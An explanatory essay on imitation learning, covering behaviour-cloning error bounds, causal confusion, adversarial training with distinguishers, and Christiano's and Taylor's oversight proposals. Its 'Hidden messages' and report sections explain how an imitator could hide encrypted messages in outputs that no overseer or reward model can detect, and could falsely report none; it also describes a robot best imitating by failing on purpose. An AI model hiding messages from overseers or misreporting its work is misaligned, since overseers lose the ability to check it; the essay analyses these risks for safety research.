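For more than a decade, the T² in the limit was a standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the T² depends partly on how developers train the imitator. The older analysis counts wrong actions, but developers usually train on the logarithm of the probability, as in the formula above, which allows a stronger guarantee.

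Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected score falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the highest total score a drawing can earn, N is the number of policies the training chooses among, and n is the number of recorded drawings. The length of the drawing, T, does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 drawings and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R, whether a drawing takes ten actions or a thousand. If every action can earn a point, R grows with T, so the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T².

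The proof is based on whole drawings instead of single actions. The imitator and the demonstrator have the same canvas until the imitator first departs from what the demonstrator would do. The chance of ever departing is therefore the same on the demonstrator's canvases as on the imitator's, and training on the demonstrator's drawings directly reduces it. After a departure the imitator may do anything, but it can't lose more than R.

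This is consistent with the earlier limit. An imitator that slips once in a thousand actions still departs from the demonstrator in about one in ten drawings of 100 actions. The new proof shows that keeping such departures rare doesn't have to take more training drawings as the drawings get longer.

There are three conditions. First, the imitator must use the same network at every step, as sketch-rnn does. Second, some setting of the network must reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and the rounded frogs suggest that sketch-rnn fell short of this. Third, the demonstrator must not act at random, but people do when they draw. With a random demonstrator, the number of recorded drawings needed can again grow with T², and Foster and colleagues proved that in the worst case asking the demonstrator for corrections doesn't help.

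The penalty for imitating a random demonstrator can be small, because it depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the score. If the drawing is equally good whichever ear comes first, varying the order adds nothing to the penalty. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, and found that imitators did no worse on longer tasks. The researchers still expect corrections from a demonstrator to help in practice, for reasons their theory doesn't cover.

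Pen movements raise a further difficulty because they are continuous. An imitator can press exactly the same button as a person, but it will almost never move a pen exactly the same distance, so if only exact matches count as correct, it is nearly always wrong, however close it gets. The proofs by Ross and colleagues and by Foster and colleagues rely on the probability of an exact match, or something equivalent, so they barely apply to continuous actions.

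*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that small errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially. It constructed tasks that look easy because the demonstrator moves smoothly and predictably, and the effects of any disturbance die away quickly. But if the imitator is also smooth, and any randomness in its actions doesn't depend on the situation, then no method of learning from the recordings alone rules out an error that grows in proportion to 1.05^T after T steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

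The reason is that the imitator doesn't know how its actions affect the world. Two machines can respond so differently to their controls that the small corrections an operator uses to keep either one steady would make the other swing out of control. If the recordings don't show which machine the imitator is running, copying the operator closely may be the wrong thing to do. In one of the researchers' simulations, sending no commands at all eventually worked better than any of the trained imitators.

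This theorem applies more closely to a robot arm with a real brush, because bristles bend and paint runs. It does not directly cover a program that draws on a digital canvas, where the pen moves exactly as far as the program specifies. If the developers know how the controls work, they can restrict the imitator to policies that keep the system steady.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around the problem. In their simulations, an imitator that used diffusion to generate its actions drifted less than plain cloning, and one that committed to four or eight actions at a time drifted even less. Stroke models already have some of these features. Sketch-rnn's randomness depends on the situation, and Sketch-HARP determines a whole stroke before producing the movements. Zang and colleagues argue that errors build up only slightly in their model, because a *Quick, Draw!* sketch has about seven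 strokes of about ten actions each, so no part of the model has to produce a long sequence. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on sequence lengths rather than measured errors.

### What the recording leaves out

Even a complete record of the pen's movements gives little information about why the person made them. In *Quick, Draw!*, the data include the word the player had to draw, such as "cat", but not the cat they had in mind. Three players could draw only the cat's face, with identical recorded strokes. One may leave out the body because a face is enough, and another because time is running out. The third may have considered drawing the cat asleep and dropped the idea before touching the screen.

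*Learning Human Perspective in Line Drawings from Single Sketches* (Yang, Foord-Kelcey and colleagues, 2025) compared 101 artists' sketches with computer renderings of the same objects. Artists tend to depart from correct perspective, for instance by drawing the round end of an object as closer to a circle than it would look from that angle. Some of these departures are deliberate, to emphasise a feature or make the shape easier to grasp, and others are imprecision, but you can't tell which from the lines alone.

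Departures from exact perspective differ between artists, and may vary from one object to another for the same artist. When Yang and colleagues fitted one rule to many of the sketches, they got an average that matched nobody's choices. So they learn a separate rule from each sketch and can apply it to the same object from nearby angles and to similar objects. People judged the resulting drawings more likely to be human work than renderings in exact perspective. The method can reproduce an artist's distortions without information about their purpose, but it has no basis for deciding when the artist would have wanted them elsewhere.

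Sketch-rnn's redrawing of the three-eyed cat is a crude version of the same problem. The network treated the third eye as unlikely because cats in the data rarely have one, but a person who draws a cat with three eyes probably does so on purpose.

### Copying the wrong cause

When a record omits the real reason for an action, or makes it hard to pick out, an imitator can rely on something else that accompanies the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Because the light is an excellent guide to whether the driver in the recordings is braking, the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a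 pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the player's previous action to the imitator's input. In the video game *Pong*, they printed that action as a small number in the corner of the screen. This imitator predicted the demonstrator's actions better than one without the number, even on recordings it hadn't trained on, but it played worse.

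They also point to a study by Wang and colleagues in which imitators learned to drive in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only some of the imitators received the car's recent path as input.

| | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without recent path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the imitator that was worse at prediction drove better on all three measures. Developers who relied on the likelihood score would have chosen the worse driver.

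In one version of this problem, the imitator relies on its own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem" and considers it widespread. (This is unrelated to Christiano's copycat.) Stroke models are natural candidates for it, since sketch-rnn takes the previous action as an input. A person drawing a cat's head curves the pen because the head is round, and stops when the outline closes. But in the recordings, the rule "keep moving the way the pen was already moving" predicts most actions very well. An imitator that learned this rule would do well at predicting the strokes in people's drawings, but when drawing on its own it would carry on past the point where a person would have closed the outline. This may contribute to sketch-rnn's rounded lines, but Ha and Eck compare them to the blur in pictures from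 autoencoders, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

More recordings of the same kind may not fix the confusion, because the misleading clue will accompany the action in those too. The developers need cases in which one occurs without the other. De Haan and colleagues train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, find situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, and ask the demonstrator what to do there. Their method needed far fewer questions than DAgger because it uses the answers only to determine which inputs matter.

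*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids such questions by varying a task's starting situation and using the results to hide misleading inputs from the imitator. The paper tests this on two simple control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The equivalent for drawing would be to hand people paper that already has some marks on it and record how they continue.

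## Learning against a distinguisher, and how capable it must be

Likelihood training and behaviour cloning score an imitator on how well it predicts what people did, not on what it draws when it works alone. The method Taylor described in her talk does score what the imitator draws, by training it to fool a distinguisher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this method, now usually called a GAN, and compared the imitator to a team of counterfeiters and the distinguisher to the police.

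### The game, step by step

The imitator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z). The distinguisher D takes a picture x and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a person drew it. One quantity measures how well the distinguisher is doing:

V = average of ln D(x) over people's drawings + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over the imitator's drawings

V is high when people's drawings get numbers near 1 and the imitator's get numbers near 0. Training goes as follows:

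1. The developers take a batch of people's drawings and have the imitator produce a batch of the same size.
2. They adjust the distinguisher to raise V.
3. They have the imitator produce another batch, work out how each pixel affected the distinguisher's estimates, and adjust the imitator to lower V.
4. They repeat these steps many times.

If the developers adjust the imitator too many times without updating the distinguisher, the imitator can end up drawing the same few pictures whatever random numbers it receives, because those pictures happen to fool that distinguisher.

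Suppose people produce a picture x with probability p(x) and the imitator produces it with probability q(x). The picture contributes p(x) · ln D(x) + q(x) · ln(1 − D(x)) to V, which is greatest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is the chance that a person drew x, if half the pictures come from people. The table gives these ideal estimates for the two imitators from the earlier example: A, which draws only faces, and B, which scribbles too much.

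| | Face | Body | Scribble | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator A | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 nats |
| Imitator B | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.10 nats |

B's scribbles score only 0.11, so B can do better by drawing fewer of them. Once B draws each kind of picture as often as people do, the ideal distinguisher returns 0.5 for every picture.

Putting the ideal estimates back into V gives −ln 4 + 2 · JS(p, q), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the last column. With m as the half-and-half mixture of the two distributions, it is

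JS(p, q) = ½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m)

It has the same value in either order and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, points out that an imitator in this ideal game is therefore not maximising likelihood. Likelihood training would penalise A without limit for leaving out bodies and scribbles, but in this game A does almost as well as B.

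Adversarial training can come closer to the copycat's promise than likelihood training does, provided the distinguisher recognises acts that no human would commit. The earlier imitator that commits such an act 1% of the time has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.003 nats. But Goodfellow and colleagues changed the imitator's objective in practice, because a distinguisher rejects the first crude drawings so confidently that V barely changes when they improve slightly. They trained the imitator to raise the average of ln D(G(z)) instead. An ideal distinguisher returns 0 for an act that no human commits, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so even a 1% chance of the act carries an unlimited penalty under this objective.

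Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the imitator's distribution converges to the human one if both networks have unlimited capacity, the distinguisher is ideal at every step, and each change to the imitator is small enough. Real networks meet none of these conditions exactly. Nobody can compute the ideal distinguisher for real drawings, because that requires knowing the probability that people would draw each picture.

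### Fooling a distinguisher with brush strokes

Developers can play the same game with an imitator that paints. In *Synthesizing Programs for Images using Reinforced Adversarial Learning*, Ganin, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) presented SPIRAL, an agent that controls a brush in an ordinary painting program. At each step it either moves the brush without painting or paints a stroke, choosing the stroke's endpoint, a point that bends its path, the pressure, the brush size and the colour.

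SPIRAL needs no recordings of people drawing. Its only reward is the distinguisher's score for the finished picture, which it gets after the last stroke. Ganin and colleagues used reinforcement learning because the painting program gives no information about how a small change in a stroke would have changed the pixels. They also found the original objective hard to optimise, so they used a variant in which the distinguisher can return any number, as long as similar pictures get similar scores. The imitator is trained to close the gap between its pictures' average score and that of the real pictures.

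SPIRAL learned to paint recognisable handwritten digits with the help of two added penalties. Ganin and colleagues penalised it for leaving the canvas blank and for starting each new continuous stroke, the second to encourage it to write a digit in one motion, as people often do. Although SPIRAL paints one stroke at a time, the distinguisher saw only the finished digit, so SPIRAL learned to imitate that, and only the stroke penalty favoured human brush movements.

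In another experiment it copied photographs of celebrities in 20 strokes. The copies were blurry but had the right background, hair colour and face position. Many strokes in the first half of a painting disappeared completely under later ones, probably because a single reward at the end makes it hard to work out which strokes contributed to it. The follow-up, *Unsupervised Doodling and Painting with Improved SPIRAL* (2019), reports that this difficulty also limits how long a drawing can be.

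Training on the distinguisher's score worked better than training on a fixed measure of error. Ganin and colleagues trained one agent to minimise the pixel-by-pixel distance to the target picture and another on the distinguisher's score. The first ended up further from the target, even when measured in pixels. One reason is that many pictures can be equally far from the target in pixels, though some are more like it in ways that matter, and the fixed measure does not reward the agent more for drawing those.

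### Playing the game with behaviour

Developers can train an AI to imitate the act of drawing itself by showing the distinguisher the actions as well. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) used a distinguisher that sees pairs of a situation and the action taken there. In drawing, a pair could be an unfinished canvas and the next stroke. The imitator is trained to produce each pair as often as the demonstrator does. With an ideal distinguisher, this minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of pairs.

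A behaviour cloner learns only from the demonstrator's canvases and can drift away from them. Ho and Ermon's method penalises the imitator for reaching a canvas that no person would have produced, whatever it does next, so training pushes it back towards the canvases people produce.

Ho and Ermon compared the two methods on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The adversarial imitator nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid task it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm.

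However, the adversarial imitator needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true score. With DAgger, the demonstrator can supply the right action for an unfamiliar canvas, but the adversarial imitator has to find it by trying actions at random. This does little harm in a drawing program but could be expensive or dangerous for an imitator of a surgeon or an engineer.

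### A distinguisher that is too weak

Taylor asked in her talk whether the distinguisher has to be smarter than the imitator, and if so, by how much. In MIRI's written version, she worries that an imitator could do very unhuman things to a picture as long as they were too subtle for a less capable distinguisher to notice. Most image generators now use diffusion instead of training against a distinguisher, but the same question applies to any system that learns from a judge of its outputs, including a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores.

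"Smarter" covers several abilities here. The distinguisher needs to be able to detect a particular departure from human behaviour, which may be much easier or much harder than producing it.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that understands grammar but not content. It would train the imitator only to write grammatical answers, whether or not they were true. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains more generally that unless the distinguisher is ideal, the imitator minimises only a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and nothing guarantees that it gets closer to the human distribution.

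The bound can be very loose. Suppose a distinguisher can't tell a cat's face from a scribble, and the only difference it can detect between people and imitator B is that people draw whole bodies 25% of the time and B does so 20% of the time. The largest divergence it could find is 0.002 nats, when the true figure is 0.10. Training would put almost no pressure on B to scribble less, and the developers would see the distinguisher doing barely better than chance, as they would if B had learned to draw like people.

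### When checking is easier than doing

With a Sudoku puzzle, the distinguisher can be much less capable than the imitator would need to be. It only has to check that the printed clues are unchanged and that each row, column and box contains every digit once, which is far less work than finding the solution. The imitator in Arbital's example can't solve the puzzles, so the distinguisher catches it every time.

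In the game, unlike in likelihood training, the developers also know the best possible result in advance. If the imitator matches people exactly, even an ideal distinguisher can only return 0.5, and V is −ln 4, or about −1.39, however much people's drawings vary. If a distinguisher reliably does better than guessing on new examples, the imitator doesn't match people exactly. Failing to beat guessing doesn't prove a match, because the distinguisher may have missed a difference.

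A distinguisher that catches every failure can still be of little use for training. A strict Sudoku checker rejects a grid with one wrong digit just as it rejects a grid of random digits, so the imitator gets no indication that it is improving. If the imitator can't do what the human does, no score will help, which is one reason Christiano proposed a version of the game in which the human cooperates.

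Checking a drawing can also be harder than making it, as with the demonstrator who signs her drawings with the product of two large primes. Taylor and colleagues note that an adversarial imitator can in principle use any algorithm, so it could pick two primes and multiply them as she does. But it could also multiply three smaller primes, and because nobody knows a quick way to tell the difference from the product alone, the game gives it no reason to copy her method.

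### Hidden messages

Taylor and colleagues' clearest example is a system that produces pictures of cats and could hide messages in them for a third party. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. To everyone else, it looks like random noise. Pictures normally contain some randomness, which an imitator could replace with an encrypted message. A distinguisher without the private key then has no effective way to tell which pictures carry a message, even if it knows the public key and is more intelligent than the imitator.

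Extra intelligence doesn't help the distinguisher detect a hidden message, because a good cipher resists anyone with a realistic amount of computing time. Taylor suggested in the talk that hiding a message might take only moderately more work as the message gets longer, while detecting it takes exponentially more, so even a system less capable than a human might have the advantage.

This does not contradict the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues. Only a tiny fraction of the pictures people might produce carry a particular message, so an ideal distinguisher would detect that all the imitator's pictures fall within that fraction. But detecting this would require a calculation that amounts to breaking the cipher.

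The argument assumes that secure public-key ciphers exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved, and that the pictures contain enough randomness to replace. Gunn, Zhao and Song's *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) offers evidence that such concealment is possible in practice. It describes a mark in Stable Diffusion's pictures that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can detect without the key. Such schemes may still fail, and *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) examines possible attacks on the codes they use.

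None of this rewards an imitator for sending messages, since its score is the same whether it sends them or not. But the training also would not remove such a habit if the system acquired it some other way, and the developers would see no sign of it in the scores.

### Plagiarism

An imitator needs only one source to plagiarise, but an overseer may have to search everything it could have copied from to catch it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that writes novels and disguises a stolen one with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the theft, although anyone who compared the two books would see it. Even an overseer much more intelligent than the system may not know which book to compare with the system's novel.

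Plagiarism is easier to deal with than encryption, because more searching helps. An overseer with a copy of the training data could compare each new drawing with every drawing in it, and the computation needed would grow only in proportion to the size of the collection.

The distinguisher is trained with those drawings as its examples of human work, so it has no reason to reject an exact copy of one. As in likelihood training, an imitator with unlimited capacity could get the best possible score on a fixed collection by reproducing it. To penalize copying, the distinguisher would need to compare the imitator's drawing with the source, rather than estimate whether a person might have drawn it.

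### What an imitator proves by passing

Two theorems show how far an imitator that passes the test can be from the human distribution. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered one with very limited variety. It has a list of m drawings, chosen at random from everything people might draw, and produces nothing else. If the distinguisher has k adjustable parameters, the imitator will almost certainly pass to within a margin ε when

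m ≥ c · k · Δ² · ln(L · L′ · k / ε) / ε²

Here c is a fixed constant, and Δ limits the size of the terms in the distinguisher's score. L limits how sharply the distinguisher's output can change with its parameters, and L′ limits how sharply the score can change with that output. If we ignore the constant, the logarithm and Δ, the list needs about k/ε² drawings. For a distinguisher with a million parameters and a margin of 0.1, that is 100 million drawings, a tiny fraction of the possible pictures on even a small grid.

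Networks with k parameters can differ from one another in only a limited number of ways that matter, so one large enough random sample will give each network nearly the same average score as the full distribution would. Letting the distinguisher study more human drawings doesn't help, because the limit comes from its own capacity.

Arora and colleagues also showed that the Jensen–Shannon divergence can be a misleading description of the actual game. They compared a bell-curve distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. The divergence is ln 2, its maximum, because an ideal distinguisher could memorise the sample and tell the two apart perfectly, but a network of limited size might find no difference.

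An imitator with a long list of real drawings is fairly harmless. It leaves things out, as imitator A does, but it never draws anything a person wouldn't. It might even satisfy its users. Arora and colleagues suggest that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, an imitator that passes this kind of test could produce pictures that look realistic to people.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, proved a result that bears more directly on Taylor's question. They constructed imitators that no distinguisher of practical size can detect, even though they are far from the target distribution. They measured this distance by how far, on average, the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

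The construction uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. For instance, a generator that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, or about one in 10³⁰. Nearly all the strings a random source would produce are missing, but no efficient test can detect this.

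The theorem has several assumptions:

- Pseudorandom generators exist even when each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Nobody has proved this, hence the "probably" in the title, but there are candidates that have resisted many kinds of attack.
- The target distribution is varied enough, in a technical sense that Chen and colleagues consider mild, and a simple network could generate it exactly.
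- The distinguisher's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and its output doesn't change too sharply when its input changes slightly.

Within these limits, the distinguisher will fail even if it is far larger and more complex than the imitator and has unlimited data. A distinguisher whose size grew exponentially would succeed, but nobody could build one for a sizeable picture. So making the distinguisher many times more capable than the imitator is not enough in general. Chen and colleagues also built such an imitator from one of the candidate generators and trained a neural network to detect it, but the network failed.

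Chen and colleagues showed that proving, without unproven assumptions, that certain imitators fool even a quite restricted class of distinguishers would settle long-standing open problems about the limits of computation. Such a proof is therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

Both theorems show that bad imitators can pass, not that training tends to produce them. Ordinary training might never find Chen and colleagues' construction. A difference that no feasible test can detect also seems not to matter for a drawing that people only look at. It is more likely to matter if someone else has information the distinguisher lacks, such as a private key, or if people act on the output. For example, a jet engine design from an AI imitating an engineer could pass every available test on paper and then fail in the air.

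### Why likelihood training leaves no room for a message

Arbital's comparison of the two methods lists "No steganography problem" as the advantage of likelihood training. This is because the imitator only outputs probabilities, which the developers score on people's drawings. The developers then pick new pictures at random according to those probabilities, so the imitator never chooses a picture.

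Suppose an imitator put the same encrypted 20-bit message in every picture. Only about one in a million human drawings would contain that message by chance, so the imitator would give all the others zero probability. Its score would be minus infinity as soon as the developers tested it on one of those. If it sent the message in half its pictures and imitated people perfectly in the rest, it would give nearly every human drawing half the probability it should. That would lower its score by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per drawing, about twice what imitator B loses by scribbling too much.

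In the adversarial game, the same imitator is not penalized. Its random numbers also come from the developers, but it can turn them into pictures in any way that fools the distinguisher, including by using them to encrypt a message. The distinguisher judges only the pictures, so the imitator never has to report how likely it was to produce the drawings that people made.

Arbital's conclusion is slightly too strong for an imitator that falls short of the best possible score. If such an imitator sent the message in 1% of its drawings, it would lose only 0.01 nats per drawing, which developers could easily overlook. But which drawings carried the message would depend on the developers' random numbers, so the imitator could not choose a particular occasion to send it.

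The protection also disappears if developers then train further with reinforcement learning, as they do with most chatbots. A reward model scores the outputs, as a distinguisher does, and it can't penalise a message it can't detect.

### A report with each output

Christiano suggested having a system give its overseer a report along with each output, to make the output easier to judge. For a story, the report might list the works it borrows from. As Taylor and colleagues describe the idea, the report should be as informative as possible even when that lowers the story's score, for instance by revealing plagiarism. Developers would therefore train the system on a mixed objective that rewards it both for output the overseer rates highly after reading the report and for making the report informative to the overseer.

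This could make plagiarism easy to detect, because the overseer would only have to check the books on the list instead of searching every book in the world. But if the system left a source off the list, the overseer would have to do the full search again to find it. Training therefore has to reward complete reports, and the overseer has to be able to recognise when a report is complete.

Taylor and colleagues also did not know what form a report should take in general. A list of sources helps detect plagiarism but not hidden messages, and a format designed for both might leave no place to disclose a third offence that nobody had anticipated. The audience at Taylor's talk pointed out that the report is itself an output of the system and may need as much checking as the story. With the cat pictures, the overseer could not check the report at all. If it falsely stated that a picture contained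 no message, nobody without the private key could prove otherwise.

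## When human and machine abilities differ

The best possible result of every training method described so far is an imitator that matches the demonstrator exactly. Machines rarely achieve this, because a machine that is better than people at some parts of a task is often worse at others. Training then produces whatever behaviour is scored as closest to the human's, which can be useless.

### A robot that learns to fail

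Christiano's main argument against the copycat, in his essay on Arbital, uses the example of a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. In 95% of trials, the human stacks the blocks in about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can easily let the pile collapse, and its failures look almost exactly like the human's.

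The table compares three things the robot might do. Its second column gives the chance that the robot and the human do the same thing in a given trial.

| Robot's behaviour | Same as human | KL(robot‖human) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always collapses | 5% | 3.00 nats | 0.59 nats | 0.95 |
| Slow success 95%, collapse 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 0.66 nats | 0.95 |
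| Always slow success | 0% | infinite | 0.69 nats | 1 |

The finite KL figure is ln(1/0.05), or ln 20. A single slow success makes it infinite, because the human never takes 10 seconds.

When the human's distribution comes first, the divergence is infinite in every row, because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds. Likelihood training still leads to the same result. If the robot's model assigns fast stacking a tiny probability that training can't change, training can only improve the term 0.05 · ln(probability of collapse) in the score, which is highest when the robot always lets the pile fall.

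Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It determines how often an ideal distinguisher that sees one trial can guess correctly, which is 97.5% of the time for both of the first two robots. Christiano says that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the human, but this depends on how one measures the difficulty. The robot that always succeeds is the one anyone would want, but it does something the human never does, and it comes last or joint last on every measure in the table.

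This can happen even if the robot sometimes succeeds at speed. Suppose it stacks the blocks in 3 seconds on 60% of its attempts and drops them on the rest. Its KL(robot‖human) is 0.56 nats, so it counts as a far better imitator than a robot that works slowly and never drops anything.

Drawing has the same problem. Suppose that 95% of the time, players in *Quick, Draw!* finish their cats with smooth, curved outlines, and the other 5% of the time they run out of time after drawing only the two straight lines of an ear. A plotter that can draw only straight lines could produce a recognisable angular cat, but no player draws cats like that, so the plotter does better on the measures in the table if it draws one ear and stops.

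One repair is to ignore the time and score only the finished pile. The robot in the second row would then match the human perfectly. Arbital discusses this kind of selective measure elsewhere. It works here only because the developer already knows that the pile matters and the time doesn't, which can't be learned from the recordings. Time would matter if the task were catching falling blocks. Even with the repaired score, the perfect imitator deliberately drops the blocks once in 20 trials.

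Christiano concluded that there is no guarantee a real imitator will do only what its user would do, and that we wouldn't want such a guarantee anyway. The system can't meet its objective, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates that objective. He thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising either the outcomes the human seems to want or a rater's score for how well the actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Since maximising has its own problems, he also looked for ways to fix imitation.

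### When no setting of the model fits

The robot is an extreme case of misspecification, in which no setting of the model can reproduce the demonstrator's behavior. Milder cases are common. A model may be too small to capture the variety in its data, or it may lack information the demonstrator used.

Foster and colleagues showed that, with behaviour cloning, longer drawings need not be worse if some setting of the network is exactly right. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that length matters again.

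Suppose a demonstrator draws every stroke cleanly in 999 drawings out of 1,000. In the remaining drawing she is trying out a new pen, and every stroke is a scribble. The imitator has no memory of earlier strokes, so it can only scribble each stroke with a fixed probability. Likelihood training sets this probability to 0.001, the share of scribbled strokes in the data. The imitator then leaves at least one scribble in about 1% of 10-stroke drawings and 63% of 1,000-stroke drawings.

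A setting of one in a million would be much better. The imitator would then complete 1,000 clean strokes 99.9% of the time, as the demonstrator does. But it would score worse, because it would give such a low probability to the one scribbled drawing.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure the gap between demonstrator and imitator with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common:

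H²(P, Q) = Σ ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²

For drawings of 1,000 strokes, the better setting in the example is about 0.002 from the demonstrator, and the one that training chooses is 0.79 away. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that there are tasks where the best setting is within ε² of the demonstrator, but likelihood training picks one whose distance grows in proportion to ε²T, where T is the number of actions, until it levels off. If the model can give zero probability to something the demonstrator does, there is no limit on how much worse the result can be than the best setting.

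A modified form of likelihood training keeps the distance to roughly T times the best possible. It requires the demonstrator's probability for each action, which developers can get from another model but not from a person. No method that adds up a separate loss for each action can do much better, including methods like DAgger, where the demonstrator corrects the imitator.

A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator avoids the dependence on T, so the recordings contain enough information to do so. Like training against a distinguisher, it sets one optimisation against another, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider it impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can stop the multiple from growing with T, even for a simple class of models. When each step has only two possible actions, developers can reduce the multiple by any constant factor by using more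 computation.

Even an ideal algorithm, one that found the closest possible imitator of the human, would choose a block-stacking robot that always fails. The squared Hellinger distance from the human is 1.55 for that robot and 1.90 for one that succeeds slowly 95% of the time.

### Small models that imitated ChatGPT

Rohatgi and colleagues mention that training a weak model to imitate a strong one is another common source of misspecification. Such imitation was a popular way to build a cheap chatbot in 2023. Developers collected ChatGPT's answers, trained a smaller open model on them, and reported that it was nearly as good as ChatGPT.

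Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on conversations people had shared online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the models' answers as equal or better.

On tests of knowledge, problem solving and programming, however, the imitators did no better than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained the difference between two learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitator's was completely wrong.

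A small model can learn ChatGPT's tone and layout from a modest number of examples, but it can't learn everything ChatGPT knows that way, because the imitation data were perhaps a thousandth the size of the original training data. So it copied the tone and layout, and crowdworkers without expert knowledge often missed its errors. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of ChatGPT answering factual questions about Wikipedia topics, and its accuracy on such questions came close to ChatGPT's.

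These models were small by today's standards, and the result doesn't mean that imitating a stronger model always fails. Developers kept using the method. The lasting lesson for evaluation is probably that human judges who compare answers side by side can mistake similar style for similar ability.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's own fix for imitation is to have the human adapt too. If the human takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks instead of 3, the robot can match the human exactly, so failing on purpose is no longer the best imitation.

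His post on Arbital sets this up as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system that is learning the task, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the distinguisher. The game resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that the source of the human examples now cooperates with the imitator:

1. Hugh and Arthur each do the task.
2. Eva receives both results and guesses which is Hugh's.
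3. If Eva is right, it gets 1 and Arthur gets −1. If Eva is wrong, it gets −1 and Arthur gets 1.
4. Hugh must always succeed at the task. Within that limit, he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.

Eva must be able to tell whether the task succeeded, but nobody has to write down what success is. In the plotter example, Hugh would draw cats with straight lines. If Arthur then left an ear unfinished, Eva could tell that the drawing wasn't Hugh's, because Hugh always finishes his cats.

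The method can teach Arthur whatever lies in the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. This can exclude tasks that both can do, if they do them in different ways. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but crossing a room isn't in the intersection because they share no way of moving.

More exactly, a task is in the intersection if Eva can't learn a rule that sorts the ways of doing it into a "Hugh" group, none of which Arthur can learn, and an "Arthur" group, none of which Hugh can learn. If training fails, Arthur is failing at the task while Hugh succeeds, and Eva can tell them apart, so she must have found such a rule. The definition therefore depends on Eva, and a more discerning Eva makes the intersection smaller.

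Christiano expected Hugh to take part in only some decisions. Normally, Arthur chooses an action x and the system carries it out. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process pauses before x is carried out. Hugh studies the situation without seeing x, asks Eva what it would regard as typical of a human, and produces his own action x′. Eva then guesses which action is Hugh's. Arthur can't predict when this comparison will happen, so it has to choose every action as if it will.

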